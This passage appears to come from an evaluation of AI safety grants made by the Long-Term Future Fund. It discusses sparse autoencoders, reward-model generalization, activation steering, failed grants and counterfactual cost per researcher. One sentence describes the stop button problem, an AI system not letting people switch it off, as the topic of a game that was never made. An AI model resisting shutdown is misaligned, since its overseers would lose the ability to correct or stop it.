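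Results are easier to find for people who went on to mentored projects. MATS followed up the 36 fellows in its four-month extension from April to July 2024, and reported that 75% had published results as a paper, a forum post or code. Of those, 57% had got work into a conference. The figures come from surveys and interviews up to about five months after the programme. They aren't comparable with Sempere's 48%, because MATS counts a published post as a result whether or not the project achieved its purpose, and the fellows had passed two rounds of selection before the extension began.

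### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known research by LTFF grantees is the work on sparse autoencoders by Logan Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and others. It addresses a basic obstacle to interpretability, which is that a single number in a language model's activations usually stands for more than one thing. The same number may be high for legal language, a programming symbol and a city, probably because the model has more concepts than numbers to represent them with, and so stores them as overlapping combinations.

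A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these combinations. It turns the activations into a much longer list of features, then uses them to rebuild the original activations. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and having many features active at once. For example, a model might have 500 activations and the autoencoder 4,000 features, with only a few dozen active for any given word. Researchers then collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and check whether they have something in common. If they do, the feature may represent a single concept inside the model.

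If the penalty is too weak, the features are as muddled as the original numbers, and if it is too strong, the rebuilt activations lose information that the model was using. A feature that is easy to name may also play a different role in the model than its name suggests, so researchers have to check what happens when they change it.

The fund gave Cunningham a grant to finish the paper and had also paid Smith about $160,000 over two years. The description of at least one of Smith's stipends mentions only language-model tools, so a reviewer who judged Smith only by that description would have missed the most important work the money helped pay for. This is a reason to judge people's work over several years, although doing so also makes it easy for a funder to credit its grant for any later success.

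Anthropic published very similar research at about the same time, and its work caused most of the excitement. The company later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and turned it up until the model mentioned the bridge in almost any conversation. The senior researcher who told Zhang and colleagues that Anthropic's version was far more valuable said that the grantees' evidence left the question open, not that they were wrong.

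If that is right, the value of the grants depends on what the independent paper added to a result the field was about to get anyway. Two teams reaching similar conclusions separately provide better evidence than one, but the second team adds less than the first would have alone. The grants look more valuable as training. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on autoencoders, which would mean a leading company had examined their work closely and wanted more of it. Even this benefit is debatable, because some LTFF donors worried about helping companies that build more capable AI.

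### Three smaller grants

Gabriel Mukobi, whom the managers had rated above the typical MATS graduate, had a $40,680 grant for a master's degree. Mukobi produced several publications that got favourable press coverage, applied to six doctoral programmes and received offers from four. Mukobi finished in March instead of June, so the fund did not have to pay the whole grant.

The managers judged Mukobi well, but that doesn't show that the grant caused the results. Mukobi already had a perfect grade average, research experience and a record of running Stanford's alignment group. Mukobi said the money replaced part-time jobs and left more time for study and research. The fair comparison is with Mukobi working part-time for nine months, perhaps publishing one paper fewer and still receiving some of the offers.

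Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant for computing time led to a published paper and a benchmark, a standard set of tests that others can use. Clymer studied reward models, which score another model's answers during training. He wanted to know whether a reward model that learns to prefer obedient answers on easy tasks will still do so on hard ones, where people can't easily check the answers. He trained the models with data from someone who couldn't judge the hard answers, then had an expert test the result.

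The reward models tended to favour answers that sounded like a person writing on the internet, rather than learning to judge whether an answer followed the instruction, even when they were very probably capable of doing better. This weakened the hope that general training in following instructions would carry over by itself. It was a useful finding for a $1,500 grant, though that figure understates the full cost because it covered computers and not the months of work. Still, this may be the clearest case in which a small grant removed a specific obstacle and a result followed.

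The $40,000 grant for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid's papers on steering came after the main research. To steer a language model, their team ran it on two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it wrote new text pushed the text towards the first prompt. In a related project, they studied a network that guides a mouse through a maze to cheese, and redirected the mouse by editing the network's activations.

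Since the grant's stated aim was a conference publication, the two preprints were at best a partial success in 2024. The findings were already on LessWrong, so only their wider audience can be credited to the grant.

### Grants with little to show

Failures are harder to document because few people announce them. For *Review of past grants*, Nicolae (2024) searched the fund's public database and found a $100,000 grant from July 2022 to a small games company. The grant was for making and marketing a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, there was no trace of the game online.

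Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the application, agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He added that most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing, and that money had been unusually plentiful at the time. Another manager believed the company had worked the hours it promised. The fund had not split the payment into stages. It often had the right to reclaim money for unsatisfactory progress, but this manager was nervous about doing so unless both sides had agreed in advance what counted as satisfactory. Tying payments to clear criteria would have helped, though setting the criteria could double the time needed to assess an application.

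This was a grant to a company for a product, so it is weak evidence about researchers. Nicolae claimed to have found many worse cases but did not list them. He said they included people who had needed a lot of money to change careers and independent researchers who had not published a paper. A manager asked for the list to check it against the fund's progress reports. Without it, readers can't tell whether these were a handful of grants or a large share. The lack of a paper is also a poor sign of failure for many grantees. By that measure, the software engineer who won a place at MATS would have counted as a failure, and so would a researcher whose results were all on LessWrong.

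One participant in the discussion argued that a fund should expect some research and career-change grants to come to nothing, because a research idea may turn out to be wrong and a person may find that a new career doesn't suit them. But someone paid to make a video or a game should nearly always make it, even if it finds no audience. On this view, a grantee's failure to deliver such a product is a sign of poor vetting, whereas a researcher may find nothing simply because the research was difficult.

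The fund argued in its defence that a few large successes would make up for many failures. A critic replied that if everyone expects most grants to fail, no grant can count as a mistake, and the managers can't learn from any of them. Another participant suggested that the fund label long shots when it made the grants, so that nobody could apply the label to failures afterwards. The managers could have gone further and written down a probability of success for each grant. After 300 grants, they would have known whether the projects they gave a 20% chance succeeded about a fifth of the time.

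One fund manager said grantees often got in touch to return money or change a grant's purpose when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop. The manager had also become less keen on speculative advocacy projects, partly because their progress reports were rarely encouraging. The fund does not seem to have published how many grantees stopped early or how many later left the field.

Some grants paid people to test whether the work suited them, so leaving the field was not always a failure. An evaluator who counted only people still in the field would record a useful test that led someone to leave as a loss.

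### What would have happened without the money

Most of the detailed success stories come from a single list. Zhang and colleagues described seven of the 141 grants at length, choosing ones that interested them and covered a range of the fund's work. They candidly included doubts and the objection to the autoencoder research. But because the fund picked these seven, readers can't infer from them how the other 134 went.

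Of the 46 grants counted earlier for study, career changes and independent research, 17 were anonymous, which makes it harder to trace the remaining grantees. If an outsider looked up the other 29 people and found 20 of them working on AI safety, the true share for all 46 could be anything from 43%, if none of the anonymous grantees had stayed in the field, to 80%, if all of them had. People who expected to leave may have been more likely to ask for privacy, which would put the true share nearer the bottom of that range, but this is a guess.

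Even a complete list of outcomes would leave the hardest problem, which is estimating how many grantees would have become researchers without a grant. Managers chose applicants who seemed able and determined, and such people often succeed without help. In an invented example, a fund makes 100 study grants of $25,000 each, and three years later 40 of the recipients are alignment researchers. The fund has spent $2.5 million, or $62,500 per researcher, but the cost of each *additional* researcher depends on how many of the 40 would have become researchers anyway.

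| Share of the 40 who would have entered anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $62,500 |
| 25% | 30 | $83,000 |
| 50% | 20 | $125,000 |
| 75% | 10 | $250,000 |
| 90% | 4 | $625,000 |

The success stories would be the same in every row. A donor who valued an extra researcher at $200,000 should support the fund in the third row but not the one in the fourth. But the donor couldn't work out which row was real from any amount of information about the 40 people's careers.

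Picking the strongest applicants can reduce the number of researchers the fund adds to the field. Suppose it has to choose between two groups of 100 applicants. In the first, 60 would become researchers with a grant, but 80% of them would have done so anyway, so the fund adds 12. In the second, only 25 would become researchers with a grant, but 80% of them need it, so the fund adds 20. The first group would look far more successful. It might still be the right choice if its members did much better research, or if the grants helped them in ways other than entering the field.

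The most likely other benefit is that grants help people start useful work sooner. Bergal quotes a grantmaker who had received a career development grant from Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker thought they would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that the grant and a fellowship had made them useful much faster. In the fourth row of the table, if the 30 people who would have entered anyway each start a year earlier, the fund gains 30 years of work. If the ten additional researchers stay for ten years each, they contribute 100. In the last row, the same assumptions give 36 years from earlier starts and 40 from additional people, so earlier starts account for nearly half the benefit. They matter even more to people who expect powerful AI soon, because those people value a year of work in 2023 much more than a year in 2033.

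Counting the jobs grantees got can overstate how much the grants added to the field. There were few jobs in technical AI safety in 2022 and 2023, and an organisation that hired a grantee usually turned somebody else down. If the person it rejected was nearly as good and left for ordinary software work, the field gained only the difference between them. The grantee would still honestly say that the grant had started their career, and the fund would count it as a success in good faith.

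The LTFF was unusually well placed to measure this, because its managers scored applications and funded those above a bar. Applicants just above and just below the bar should have been similar, except that only those above it received money. If 35% of those just above the bar and 25% of those just below it were in the field three years later, the grants would have added about ten researchers per 100 grantees, as in the fourth row of the table. Comparing people who applied at the same time would also help separate the effect of a grant from that of FTX's collapse.

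The comparison would apply only to borderline applicants, and a grant might do more, or less, for someone the managers were sure about. Some of those refused got money from another funder, which would make the LTFF's grants look less useful than funding in general. There might also be too few people near the bar to tell a real difference of ten percentage points from chance. With 100 people on each side, a gap of that size would turn up by luck fairly often. People the fund had refused would have little reason to answer its questions, so an evaluator would have to look for them online, as Sempere did, and might again miss careers that left little public trace.
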